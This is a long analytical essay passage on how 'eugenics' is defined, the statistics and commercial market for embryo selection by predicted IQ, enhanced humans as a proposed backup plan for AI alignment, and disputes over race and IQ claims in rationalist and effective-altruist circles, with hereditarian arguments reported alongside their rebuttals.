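The cash payment coerces nobody, but it meets the narrow definition because the government treats one social group as better stock than another. For the same reason, it cannot count as liberal eugenics. If the government paid graduates only because long study delays parenthood, the policy would not be eugenic under any definition that depends on aims. Some writers look at effects instead of aims. The historian Daniel Kevles, whom Veit and colleagues cite, would call subsidised contraception eugenic or dysgenic (improving or worsening inherited traits) if it changed the gene pool. Much tax and housing policy would probably qualify by that standard too, which would make the word useless as an accusation.

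Screening for Down's syndrome is the most common example, although it has little to do with heredity. Most people with the condition have an extra chromosome that arose by chance in an egg or sperm cell, and few have children, so screening hardly changes what later generations inherit. It therefore fits badly with definitions such as "the attempt to improve the human gene pool", which *“Eugenics talk” and the language of bioethics* (Wilkinson, 2008) takes from a philosophical encyclopaedia. The wide definition covers screening because parents are choosing by genetic make-up. Under the narrow definition, people dispute whether routinely offering the test ranks disabled people below others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which 80 to 90% of parents ended the pregnancy after a diagnosis of certain disorders.

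The result is clearer for a fatal disease such as Tay-Sachs, which usually kills in early childhood. A child has the disease only if both parents pass on the faulty gene. If both parents are carriers, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease, a one-in-two chance of being a healthy carrier and a one-in-four chance of lacking the faulty gene. Two-thirds of the healthy embryos are therefore carriers. A child with the disease dies without passing the gene on, but a healthy sibling born instead may well pass it on. Screening only for the disease therefore makes the faulty gene slightly more common. Veit and colleagues call genetic counselling for groups at risk of such diseases perhaps the "most straightforwardly eugenic policy", but it does nothing to purify a gene pool, and its obvious purpose is to spare children and their families the disease.

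Screening embryos for predicted IQ uses the same kind of measure that Californian doctors used to decide whom to sterilise. This is a good reason for suspicion, but a couple who screen their embryos are choosing among their own possible children and forcing nobody. Wilson's definition excludes them if they want a clever child for the child's own sake, but it includes someone who urges thousands of couples to do the same so that the population becomes cleverer. Some philosophers argue from public benefit. Allen Buchanan, for example, defends research on enhancement partly because it would help economic growth. Agar is less sure that cleverer is always better, and asks whether a child with an IQ of 160 would have a freer life than one with a more moderate score.

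### Whether free choice is enough

Critics of liberal eugenics argue that parents acting freely could produce much the same population as a eugenic state would. Parents may make the same choices because they share a prejudice, or because they fear that their child will fall behind other children. Doctors add to the pressure when they offer a test as routine, since a woman who declines it may have to explain herself. Part of the competition would also be futile. If every couple selected for height, no child would gain an advantage, but the first couple to stop would put their own child at a disadvantage.

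Because genetic selection is expensive, it could add inherited advantages to the ones wealthy parents already buy their children. Defenders reply that new technologies start out expensive and then spread, as literacy did, or that the state could pay for the useful ones. IVF gives little support to the first reply, since doctors have offered it for decades and many people who want it still cannot afford it.

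Disability-rights critics are more concerned with the message that screening out a condition sends to people who already have it. The scholar Marsha Saxton words that message as "It is better not to exist than to have a disability". Many who make this *expressivist argument* support abortion rights. Adrienne Asch distinguished a woman who doesn't want any child now from one who wants a child but rejects this one after learning a single fact about it. Asch thought that this fact comes to stand for everything else the child might have been.

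The usual answer is that people can value a person and still wish to prevent the condition. One of Veit's co-authors has type 1 diabetes and supports preventing it, while recognising that fewer new cases would mean fewer people who share the condition and less research into treatment. The answer is weaker for people who regard their disability as part of who they are, as many Deaf people do. It also assumes that parents know what life with the condition is like. Chris Kaposy, who is pro-choice and has written a book in favour of having children with Down's syndrome, argues that many decisions to abort rest on misinformation and bias. He proposes giving parents better information, which leaves the choice with them.

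Defenders of reproductive freedom reply to the critics that a state that forbids parents to select against a disability, or for intelligence, takes control of reproduction for the good of society, as the old eugenicists wanted. Savulescu wants society to attack prejudice directly and leave parents' choices alone. Sparrow (2010), in *Liberalism and Eugenics*, denies that Agar can escape the dilemma: if parents choose freely, majority taste may determine which children are born, and if the state restrains them, officials decide.

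The appeal to freedom is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker argument that the results would be harmless, because a choice that should be legal can still do damage when millions of people make it. It also supports Agar's position better than Savulescu's, since Savulescu says parents are free to choose but ought to choose the best. Sparrow objects that if parents must have the best child they can, and a stranger's embryo has better prospects than any of their own, they would seem to have a duty to use the stranger's. Savulescu allows other moral reasons to outweigh the duty, presumably including the wish for one's own biological child.

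### One word, two meanings

Wilkinson wants bioethicists to stop using the word "eugenics" because it recalls sterilisation and genocide. Cavaliere would keep the word but define it as neutrally as possible, citing psychological evidence that the wording of a question can change people's moral judgements.

Changing definitions halfway through an argument can mislead readers. Suppose a critic shows that someone supports letting couples screen embryos for IQ, which is support for eugenics under the wide definition. If the critic then brings up Carrie Buck and the Nazi courts, which were eugenic under the narrow definition, readers may condemn that person for views nobody has shown them to hold.

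Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse, by showing that nearly everyone accepts some eugenics in the wide sense and then making the historical movement sound milder than it was. Veit and colleagues reject forced sterilisation and murder outright, but their definition omits Galton's unsuitable "races or strains of blood". A defender can also reply "I oppose coercion, so I am not a eugenicist". This is true under half of the narrow definition, but it doesn't answer the disability-rights critique.

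Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper concerns eugenics in the wide sense because it is about embryo selection. A critic can object that such selection insults disabled people or widens inequality, but has to argue for that claim. To condemn the two men in the same way as the officials who ran California's institutions, the critic would need evidence that they favour force or regard some groups as genetically inferior.

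## Proposals to raise human intelligence by choosing or altering embryos

Besides Shulman and Bostrom, other prominent people in these movements have written about breeding, selecting or engineering cleverer children, and Torres collects remarks by several of them in Truthdig. Some of the remarks look weaker as evidence when read in context, and most are not recommendations. The clearest recommendations came in 2025, when companies began openly offering to let parents choose embryos by predicted IQ.

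### Dysgenics

*Dysgenics* is the supposed decline of a valued inherited trait because people with less of it have more children. Fear of such a decline helped motivate the sterilisation laws and restrictions on immigration, so the word understandably alarms critics.

Bostrom used it in *Existential Risks* (2002), in a list of ways that civilisation might stall or collapse and never recover. He wrote that an advanced society might depend on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. If this continued for a long time, he wrote, humanity might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species.

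Torres quotes this passage but leaves out the rest of the entry, in which Bostrom largely discounts the worry. Bostrom noted that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), though he thought it unsettled whether the rise reflected real gains. He expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes linked to intellectual capacity and health, and he thought natural evolution was in any case far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. He judged this whole class of risks much less probable than sudden disasters, and wrote that it should not "play a dominant role in our thinking". The entry is therefore poor evidence that Bostrom feared dysgenic decline, and better evidence that in 2002 he already expected parents to choose their children's genes.

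In a 2017 book chapter, Bostrom and his long-time collaborator Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". The sentence recommends nothing and makes no claim about race. But Torres found that the chapter's sources for it are three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which got its result partly by including nonwhite people, who had lower average scores and more children.

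Alexander went further, writing on his blog that "dysgenics is real". As quoted by Truthdig, he argued that more educated people have, on average, more of the genes that favour intelligence but fewer children, so the genetic average must be falling. He acknowledged that scientists disagree, but found the people who accept the decline more convincing. He thought the decline was too slow to be "apocalyptic".

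A formula from animal breeding shows how slow the decline might be. The change per generation equals the trait's heritability times the gap between the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average of their whole generation. If the parents' average is one IQ point lower and the heritability is 0.5, the genetic average falls by half a point per generation, or about two points in a century. The Flynn effect raised scores by about three points a decade in many countries. Even if Alexander is right that the genetic average is falling, there would be no reason to try to change birth rates.

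Torres also cites a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky worried about falling IQ scores in Norway, but the context of the tweet counts against Torres's charge. Yudkowsky pointed out that the fall appeared within families, so neither immigration nor dysgenic reproduction could explain it. Brothers have the same parents, so a difference between them can't come from which couples had more children.

### A eugenics exercise and cloned scientists

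In 2012 someone asked Yudkowsky how he would design a eugenics programme, and told him to be creative. He answered with a ten-part recipe. He wrote that the "real step 1" would be to read the three best modern textbooks on animal breeding. He then described a system of taxes and benefits based on how much each child was likely to cost society or contribute to it. Parents who were going to have a valuable child would receive a large cash bonus in advance and plenty of free childcare, so that they could have more children.

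Torres calls this "a fictional exercise" and fairly cites it as a sign of how comfortable the community is with eugenics. The context rules out the claim that Yudkowsky was campaigning for such a programme, but it doesn't make the content milder. A state that puts a price on children before birth is much closer to the old eugenics than a couple choosing among embryos is.

MacAskill's remark about cloning comes from *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism, where he considers how a shrinking population might slow technological progress. He writes that cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities, or engineering people to be better at research, could make up for the smaller population, and he makes a similar point about machines that do research. The remark is conditional, and Torres quotes no passage in which MacAskill recommends cloning anyone. A critic can still object to treating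 children as a supply of researchers.

### How much one choice among ten embryos would add

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) tried to calculate what selection could achieve. They expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. The procedure starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a *polygenic score*. The couple then has the embryo with the highest score implanted.

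The expected IQ gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, rather than one at random, is the product of two numbers. The first is how far the best of *n* draws from a bell curve falls above the mean, on average. This is 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The second is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same parents. Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples and used a standard deviation of 7.5 points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table. For ten embryos, that gives 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 IQ points.

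The 7.5 follows from a simple model. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is 112.5. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies between siblings, which leaves 56.25, whose square root is 7.5. The estimate assumes that a laboratory can read every relevant genetic difference without error.

Real predictors are much less accurate. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), the independent researcher Gwern Branwen extended the calculation and estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, and about 3 with the best polygenic score then available. The geneticist Sasha Gusev reached similar results in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He estimated that a published polygenic score for IQ explains 4.9% of the variance, and that a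 predictor of this type could explain at most 14%. Half of that variance is between siblings, so at the 14% limit the standard deviation of predicted IQ among sibling embryos is 15 × √(0.14 ÷ 2), or about 4 points.

Nucleus Genomics claims a larger gain, 14.3 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points. The smaller figure is the relevant one because a couple who skipped the test would be unlikely to implant the lowest-scoring embryo.

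| Predictor | Spread among siblings (IQ points) | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's model, from its own figures | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Published score cited by Gusev | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The column for five embryos is more realistic because a typical IVF cycle produces about five, according to *Superbabies: Putting The Pieces Together*, and some of those will not result in a pregnancy.

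Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of the variation among siblings, which is above Gusev's ceiling of 14%. The two figures may be closer than they look, because the IQ test in UK Biobank, the British database behind much of this research, is short and noisy. Scores from two sittings correlate at about 0.61. If Gusev's ceiling comes from similarly noisy tests, correcting for the noise would raise it to about 23%.

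Even if the company's figures are right, the prediction for any one child is imprecise. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of 10.6 points within a family. On that assumption, the embryo that Nucleus ranks first of ten would grow up to outscore a random one of the other nine about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Ten rounds and 130 points

Torres also mentions gains of up to 130 points, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom got by repeating the selection many times. In *iterated embryo selection*, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. The cells would need six months or less to mature in each round. Because nobody has to grow up between rounds, ten rounds might take about five years, compared with more than two centuries for ordinary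 breeding. The 130 points average 13 per round, slightly more than the 11.5 from a single choice among ten embryos, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

The technique depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the EA Forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first baby born that way. The technique also depends on a perfect predictor. With the published score in the table, ten rounds would add 36 points if every round worked as well as the first, but later rounds would add less because selection uses up the genetic variation it works on. The DNA markers in a score also often only lie near the variants that matter, and each new mixing of chromosomes separates more of them from those variants. Shulman and Bostrom themselves warned about inbreeding. To avoid it, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part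 of its selection to remove harmful genes, and the children would be less closely related to the people raising them.

An IQ of 230 also means very little. It is 8.7 standard deviations above average, and on a bell curve only about one person in 450 quadrillion would score that high, so there would be nobody to compare such a person with. The figure represents many gene variants whose combined effect nobody has observed.

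### What companies sell and what experts think of it

Surveys have found that between 13% and 28% of people approve of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterward.

Companies have begun selling trait-based embryo selection without waiting for approval. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (Alexander, 2025) traces the market's growth. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021, and Orchid followed in 2023, but both firms limited themselves to health. In June 2025 Nucleus added predictions of IQ, height and eye colour. Within weeks, Herasight released a predictor that it estimated was worth 6 to 9 IQ points. Jonathan Anomaly, one of the philosophers who, with Veit, argued that eugenics in the wide sense is defensible, now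 speaks for Herasight. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, he expects selection to come first because editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for use in clinics, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising for American industry, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop several claims, but Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The company was still offering predictions of intelligence in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says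 it helps parents* (2026). Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* also objects to the phrase "genetic optimization", because the test only ranks existing embryos and does not improve them.

The main scientific difficulty is confounding. Researchers build a score by comparing many unrelated adults, and a variant that is common in prosperous families will seem to raise IQ even if it does nothing in the brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, which is why a score can predict IQ well in the general population but poorly within a family. Gusev describes a UK Biobank result in which the effects of genes on a person's own cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same genes in the parents. He doubts that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children, and takes the result as a sign that researchers don't yet understand what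 these scores measure.

Alexander, who declares a conflict of interest, thinks the technology probably works. He notes that the rival companies attack one another's methods in public, so it would be hard to hide that a product did nothing. He also gives weight to the endorsement of Alex Young, a geneticist whose work critics often cite against polygenic scores. But Young had been working with Herasight, one of the companies, so his endorsement is weaker evidence than the sibling tests, which suggest a real effect of a few IQ points. Nobody has yet followed a group of children born from selected embryos to see whether the effect appears.

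The effect also depends on ancestry, because most of the data come from people of European descent. Herasight reports that choosing among five embryos cuts a child's risk of diabetes by 47% for a European couple and 29% for an African one.

### Cleverer humans as a plan for AI alignment

Some people in AI safety want enhancement for a reason unrelated to fertility clinics: they think present-day humans may not be clever enough to make superhuman AI safe. Shulman did some of his work on embryo selection at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a note announcing the embryo study, explains the interest. Iterated selection might be one of only two ways of raising human intelligence far enough to change the odds of getting "Friendly AI", an older name for safe superhuman AI, before somebody built the unsafe kind.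 (The other was copying human brains into computers.)

MIRI was unsure whether making humanity much cleverer would be for the better. It might make people wiser. But work on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so a supply of brilliant researchers might speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

*How to Make Superbabies*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, is far less hesitant. Its main author, who writes as GeneSmith, runs a gene-editing start-up. LessWrong readers were already interested in the subject, and the post drew more than 360 comments. It argues that selection is limited, since choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12 IQ points, while making 500 edits to a single embryo would add about 50. Laboratories could not make that many edits in an embryo before its cells divide, so GeneSmith proposes editing stem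 cells, checking them, and then growing them into an embryo. The best laboratories had managed about 10 cumulative edits. The crucial step, growing a healthy primate from such cells, still required an experiment and $4 million in funding.

GeneSmith calls superbabies "a backup plan" in case nobody solves alignment. The plan depends on several premises:

1. People with today's abilities will not solve alignment in time.
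2. Enhanced people would be much better at it.
3. They would grow up before superhuman AI arrives.
4. They would use their abilities to make AI safe, and would themselves be safe for everyone else.

Embryo selection alone gives little support to the second premise. Among 10,000 children typical of the whole population, about 14 would have IQs above 145. If all their parents used Nucleus's predictor to choose the best of ten embryos, and it worked as claimed, there would be about 46. The number would more than triple, but adding those 32 people would take thousands of families, and most of the 32 would do something other than AI research. The argument needs editing on the scale that GeneSmith describes. One commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* calculated that errors GeneSmith had already conceded inflated the editing gains by about 50%, so correcting them would reduce a gain of 50 points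 to about 34. The same commenter thought that better predictors might roughly make up the difference. Another objected that the effects of hundreds of edits might not add up, since many could push the same feature of the brain past its best level.

The third premise is the weakest. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. GeneSmith thinks AI is more than 50% likely to take over before the first superbabies grow up. He thinks gene editing would matter strategically in perhaps 10–20% of futures, in which a war, a disaster or slow progress delays superhuman AI. For anyone who expects superhuman AI soon, the plan makes sense only alongside a long pause in AI development.

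Commenters disagreed most about the fourth premise. One argued that humans have treated less intelligent species terribly and that a new, more intelligent kind of human might treat the rest of us the same way. Another replied that about 99% of people are kind or at least harmless, which would make them far safer than an AI with unknown goals. Somebody also mentioned Bankman-Fried, whose example could support the first commenter's side. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, the neuroscientist Fekete (2026) makes a general point about altering adult brains: "Greater capability and greater worth are different things". But he also thinks that growing machine intelligence may make enhancement necessary.

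One commenter complained that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had pushed for genetic enhancement without explaining his reasoning very openly. Cremer described the same habit of deference. But commenters also criticized the statistics, biology and politics in detail, and GeneSmith later corrected the post, cutting the estimated gain in life expectancy to a third of the original figure.

The Berkeley Genomics Project also promotes germline engineering, which means making changes to DNA that later generations inherit, and has published an essay on its possible dangers. A supporter in the LessWrong discussion defends "genomic liberty", under which parents would be allowed and helped to make genetic choices, within some limits. The same discussion includes a call to develop the technology as fast as possible "within the bounds of safety and sanity" because of existential risk.

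### The case for enhancement

The argument for enhancement that does not depend on AI has three premises: higher intelligence generally makes lives or societies better, selecting or editing embryos can raise intelligence with acceptable downsides, and it is permissible for parents to choose among their possible children.

Bostrom and Ord defended the first premise in 2006 with the *reversal test*. They ask anyone who thinks that raising average intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. Hardly anyone thinks it would. An objector who rejects both changes must believe that the present level is close to the best possible one, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless there is some reason for it. If the objector can't give a reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way.

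There can be good reasons to think the current level of human intelligence is best. Evolution may have balanced intelligence against something else, such as the energy a brain uses, or the change itself may be risky. To address worries about the change itself, Bostrom and Ord added a second case. A poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so scientists develop a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. If nobody would put the poison back to prevent this, it is hard to argue that the original level was best.

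The reversal test is a good answer to people who think greater intelligence would be bad in itself. It is much less useful against critics of embryo selection, because most of them object to the method. Removing lead from water pipes, for example, protects children's intelligence without involving any choice about who is born. A critic can therefore welcome a more intelligent population and still oppose ranking embryos.

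The second premise looks stronger for small changes than for large ones. Gusev warns that genes which help one trait may harm another, and Alexander discusses a known link between genes for higher IQ and anorexia. Alexander points out that parents whose unselected daughter got into Harvard wouldn't be dismayed at her slightly higher risk of anorexia. Choosing among ten natural embryos also produces a child within the range of ordinary siblings. That reply doesn't extend to hundreds of edits, which could produce genetic combinations that no human has ever had. GeneSmith also advises caution about going beyond the natural range.

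Alexander concludes that "obviously it's worth it" for couples who are already using IVF, accept the companies' figures and can easily afford the test. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos, though it tests only for health.

### The case against

Critics' most practical argument is still that richer families can buy the advantage first, which would worsen inequality because intelligence helps people compete for money and status. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying. Alexander answers that the cost of reading a genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100 now, but he concedes that IVF, at about $15,000 in the United States, has hardly become cheaper in twenty-five years. He proposes public funding, writing that "The government should be begging people to select embryos", chiefly because healthier people would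 save it money.

Another objection, made by Fechtel (2026) in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, is that these companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Only 2–3% of American babies come from IVF. If other parents felt obliged to keep up, women who could conceive without help would go through weeks of hormone injections and minor surgery for an average gain of perhaps five IQ points. As with height, some of the advantage would vanish once everybody had it. This pressure seems a stronger objection than inequality, because free IVF for all would increase the pressure.

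Both arguments support public funding, honest advertising and perhaps limits on the market, but neither shows that a couple who screen their embryos do wrong. The expressivist argument does apply to the couple's own choice, but it is weaker against choosing an IQ of 106 over 100 than against screening out a disability, since few people define themselves by having an average IQ.

### Which of these proposals are eugenics

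These proposals are all eugenics in the broad sense, because each would influence the inherited traits of future people. They differ in what they recommend and in who would decide.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what embryo selection could do. They considered national outcomes and scientific progress as well as families, but the practice they analysed is liberal eugenics because it leaves the choice to parents. The same is true when a couple buys from Nucleus or Herasight. Alexander recommends that parents use the technology and that governments pay for it. This is still liberal eugenics if the state funds whatever parents choose, but a government that begged people to select would no longer be neutral in Agar's sense. The argument that selection would save public money also has an unpleasant history, although Alexander proposes an offer, whereas the Californian institutions used force.

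GeneSmith's plan also meets Wilson's definition, which requires an aim beyond one's own child. The post proposes to focus "humanity's collective genetic endowment into a single generation" so that this generation can solve everyone's problems. The plan is a form of eugenics that aims to benefit the population and does not use coercion. It falls outside the narrow definition unless its supporters come to regard other people as inferior stock.

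Yudkowsky's 2012 exercise comes closest to the narrow definition. In it, the state ranks children by expected value and uses taxes to influence which parents have more children. It ranks individual children, not races or classes, but parents who already have money and education would probably receive most of the bonuses.

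## Claims about race and IQ in rationalist and effective-altruist circles

People can support embryo selection without holding any particular view about race, but some prominent people in or near these movements have also taken seriously the idea that racial groups differ genetically in intelligence. Supporters of the idea call it *human biodiversity*, or HBD. Winegard (2026), a supporter, thinks it is going mainstream, as he writes in *Human Biodiversity's Genteel Revolution*. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises effective altruism on his blog, calls it "the latest iteration of modern race science" in *Blog update*.

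### Average scores and their causes

Black Americans score lower on IQ tests, on average, than white Americans. The gap was about 15 points, or one standard deviation, when Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve* in 1994. Hardly anyone denies that the scores differ, but people disagree about the cause. Hereditarians think genes explain part of the gap, while their opponents think differences in wealth, health, schooling and treatment explain it.

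Herrnstein and Murray thought it "highly likely" that genes and environment both contributed to racial differences in IQ, and called themselves "resolutely agnostic" about the mix. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) objected that they were agnostic only about the size of a genetic disadvantage, and had left out the possibility that Black Americans have a genetic advantage which a worse environment more than cancels. Block didn't claim that this was likely, but he argued that "no genetic difference" looks extreme only to someone who has already ruled out a Black genetic advantage.

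The case for a genetic cause usually starts from *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation, within one population and its environment, that is associated with genetic variation. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so identical twins should be more alike in a trait that depends on genes. The simplest formula doubles the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, which gives a heritability of 2 × (0.95 − 0.55), or 0.8.

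A high heritability does not mean that genes fix a trait. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is very low, because most of the variation comes from accidents and from problems in the womb. Wearing earrings was highly heritable when only women wore them, because the variation matched a chromosomal difference between women and men. Murray once mistakenly applied the figure to individuals. Block quotes him telling an interviewer that 60% heritability meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person", though Murray complained that the magazine reporting it had taken him out of context.

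### One bag of seed in two soils

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen cited the heritability of IQ among white people as evidence that the IQ gap between white and Black people had a genetic cause. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered with an example about seed corn. A gardener plants two handfuls of genetically varied seed from the same bag, one in uniformly good soil and the other in uniformly poor soil. Every plant in a plot has the same environment, so any differences in height within the plot must come from genes, and heritability there is 100%. But the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

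Suppose the plants average 200 cm in the good soil and 150 cm in the poor soil, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each plot. Pooling two equal plots would give a variance of 100 from genes and 625 from soil, so heritability would drop from 100% to about 14% even though the plants are the same. The seed in the poor soil could even have better genes for height, and nobody could tell from the heritability within each plot.

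The philosopher Neven Sesardic thinks his colleagues rely too heavily on such points. In *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* (2000), he argues that their criticisms are misconceived and have little to do with the empirical questions scientists debate. He has a point, because a hereditarian need not claim that heritability within groups proves anything about the gap. They need only argue that when heritability is high, environmental differences have too little effect to produce a gap this large.

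Herrnstein and Murray made that argument with a calculation. If heritability is 60%, environments account for 40% of the variance in IQ, so their effects have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.4, or about 9.5 points. For the environment to explain the whole 15-point gap, the average Black American's environment would have to be 1.6 standard deviations below the white average, worse than about 94% of white people's. Gaps in income and school quality are smaller than that, so Herrnstein and Murray found a purely environmental explanation implausible.

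Block's best reply uses the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores. Dutch 18-year-olds tested in 1982 scored 21 points higher than those tested in 1952. By the same calculation, 99% of the 1982 group must have had a better environment than the average member of the 1952 group. That sounds even less plausible, but the cause must have been environmental, since genes cannot have changed so much in thirty years. The calculation fails because it measures how much environments vary *within* a group and misses whatever affects the whole group at once, as the soil does.

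Such influences on Black Americans could include discrimination and the legacy of slavery. Block cites the anthropologist John Ogbu, who found that low-caste minorities in several countries scored 10 to 15 points below the majority. One of these minorities, the Buraku of Japan, seemed to do as well as other Japanese people after emigrating to the United States. This evidence is only suggestive, because emigrants may be unusually able or determined.

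Discrimination can also raise a heritability estimate. Block imagines a society that regularly beats red-haired children over the head. Identical twins have the same hair colour, so either both would be beaten or neither would, and a twin study would count the resulting brain damage as a genetic effect. Nobody knows how much of the heritability of IQ comes from other people's reactions to inherited traits.

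### What geneticists and psychologists conclude

Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, find no scientific evidence of substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races. About 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 4% between continents. These figures alone don't rule out a substantial genetic difference in intelligence, because a trait such as skin colour can differ sharply between populations that are otherwise very similar. But geneticists have found no genes with a large effect on intelligence that differ in this way. If thousands of genes each have a tiny effect, they are very unlikely to have all shifted in the same direction in one population by chance, and nobody has a convincing account of why natural selection would have favoured intelligence more in Europe than elsewhere.

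Lala and Feldman also think that the usual heritability estimates for IQ, 0.5 to 0.8, are too high, because parents pass on culture as well as genes. Models that include culture give 0.29 to 0.42.

Polygenic scores have not strengthened the hereditarian case. One score for years of education explained 11 to 13% of the variation among people of European descent but 1.6% among African Americans. The confounding that affects embryo scores also distorts comparisons between populations. *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology* (Bird, Jackson and Winston, 2024) illustrates this with the borrowed example of a "chopstick gene". A study of who uses chopsticks would find many associated genetic variants, but only because those variants are common in East Asia. Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist who argues that genes matter a good deal for success in life, calls the inference from differences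 within groups to differences between them "a leap that only fools would make", as quoted in *Lottery, luck, or legacy*, a review of her book.

Psychologists are less united than geneticists. Bird and colleagues count more than 350 articles and books since 2012 that treat races as biological categories and attribute gaps in test scores, income or crime partly to genes. They argue that this work would fail the ordinary standards of evolutionary biology. For example, a 2019 study by Lasker and others attributed over 60% of the test-score gap to genes because people with more European ancestry scored higher. The study controlled for parents' education, but ancestry also correlates with family wealth, school quality and exposure to toxins. Bird tested directly for natural selection on cognitive traits between African and European populations and found no evidence of it.

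Others dispute the count. *Content meta-analysis of a racial hereditarian research "bibliography" reveals minimal support* (2025) reports that 30% of the listed publications were unrelated to the subject. If correct, that is an embarrassing error rate, but it does not answer the criticisms of method. The reply appeared in *Intelligence*, one of the journals that Bird and colleagues accuse of publishing most of this research.

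Nobody has good evidence of a genetic contribution, or of which group it would favour, and the Dutch scores show that environments can produce a gap of this size. None of this proves that the genetic contribution is exactly zero.

### Alexander's email and *The New York Times*

A person can hold the hereditarian view, reject it but still invite and promote people who hold it, or avoid those people but defend their right to speak. Scott Alexander's case shows how hard it is to tell these positions apart.

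In 2020 Alexander learned that *The New York Times* planned to print his full name in an article about his blog. As a psychiatrist, he did not want patients reading his daily opinions, so he deleted the blog in protest. Effective altruists argued about this. *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection*, a forum post, was scathing about his complaint, while one reply to it called the newspaper's plan "clearly bad".

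Cade Metz's article appeared in February 2021. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and in another had pointed out Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander replied that the first post was about poverty. In it, he had agreed with Murray that telling a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker to learn programming was no answer, and that a guaranteed basic income might be. He called Murray's views on race offensive and said the suggestion that he shared them was a "falsehood".

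Alexander was right about the post, which concerns class and does not support the impression a reader would get from Metz's two sentences. But he did not say in his statement what he thought caused the gap.

Later in 2021 a former acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014. Brennan thought Alexander was misleading people about his relationship to the *neoreactionaries*, an online far-right movement hostile to democracy. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by the pseudonymous critic segyges, reproduces the text. The email's first point is that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". The email's writer asks Brennan never to tell anyone. He calls neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", lists HBD among the things he learned from it, and says he criticises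 the movement partly to spread its good parts.

According to Thorstad, Alexander has never denied writing the email and declined to comment when Thorstad asked about it, so the email is probably genuine.

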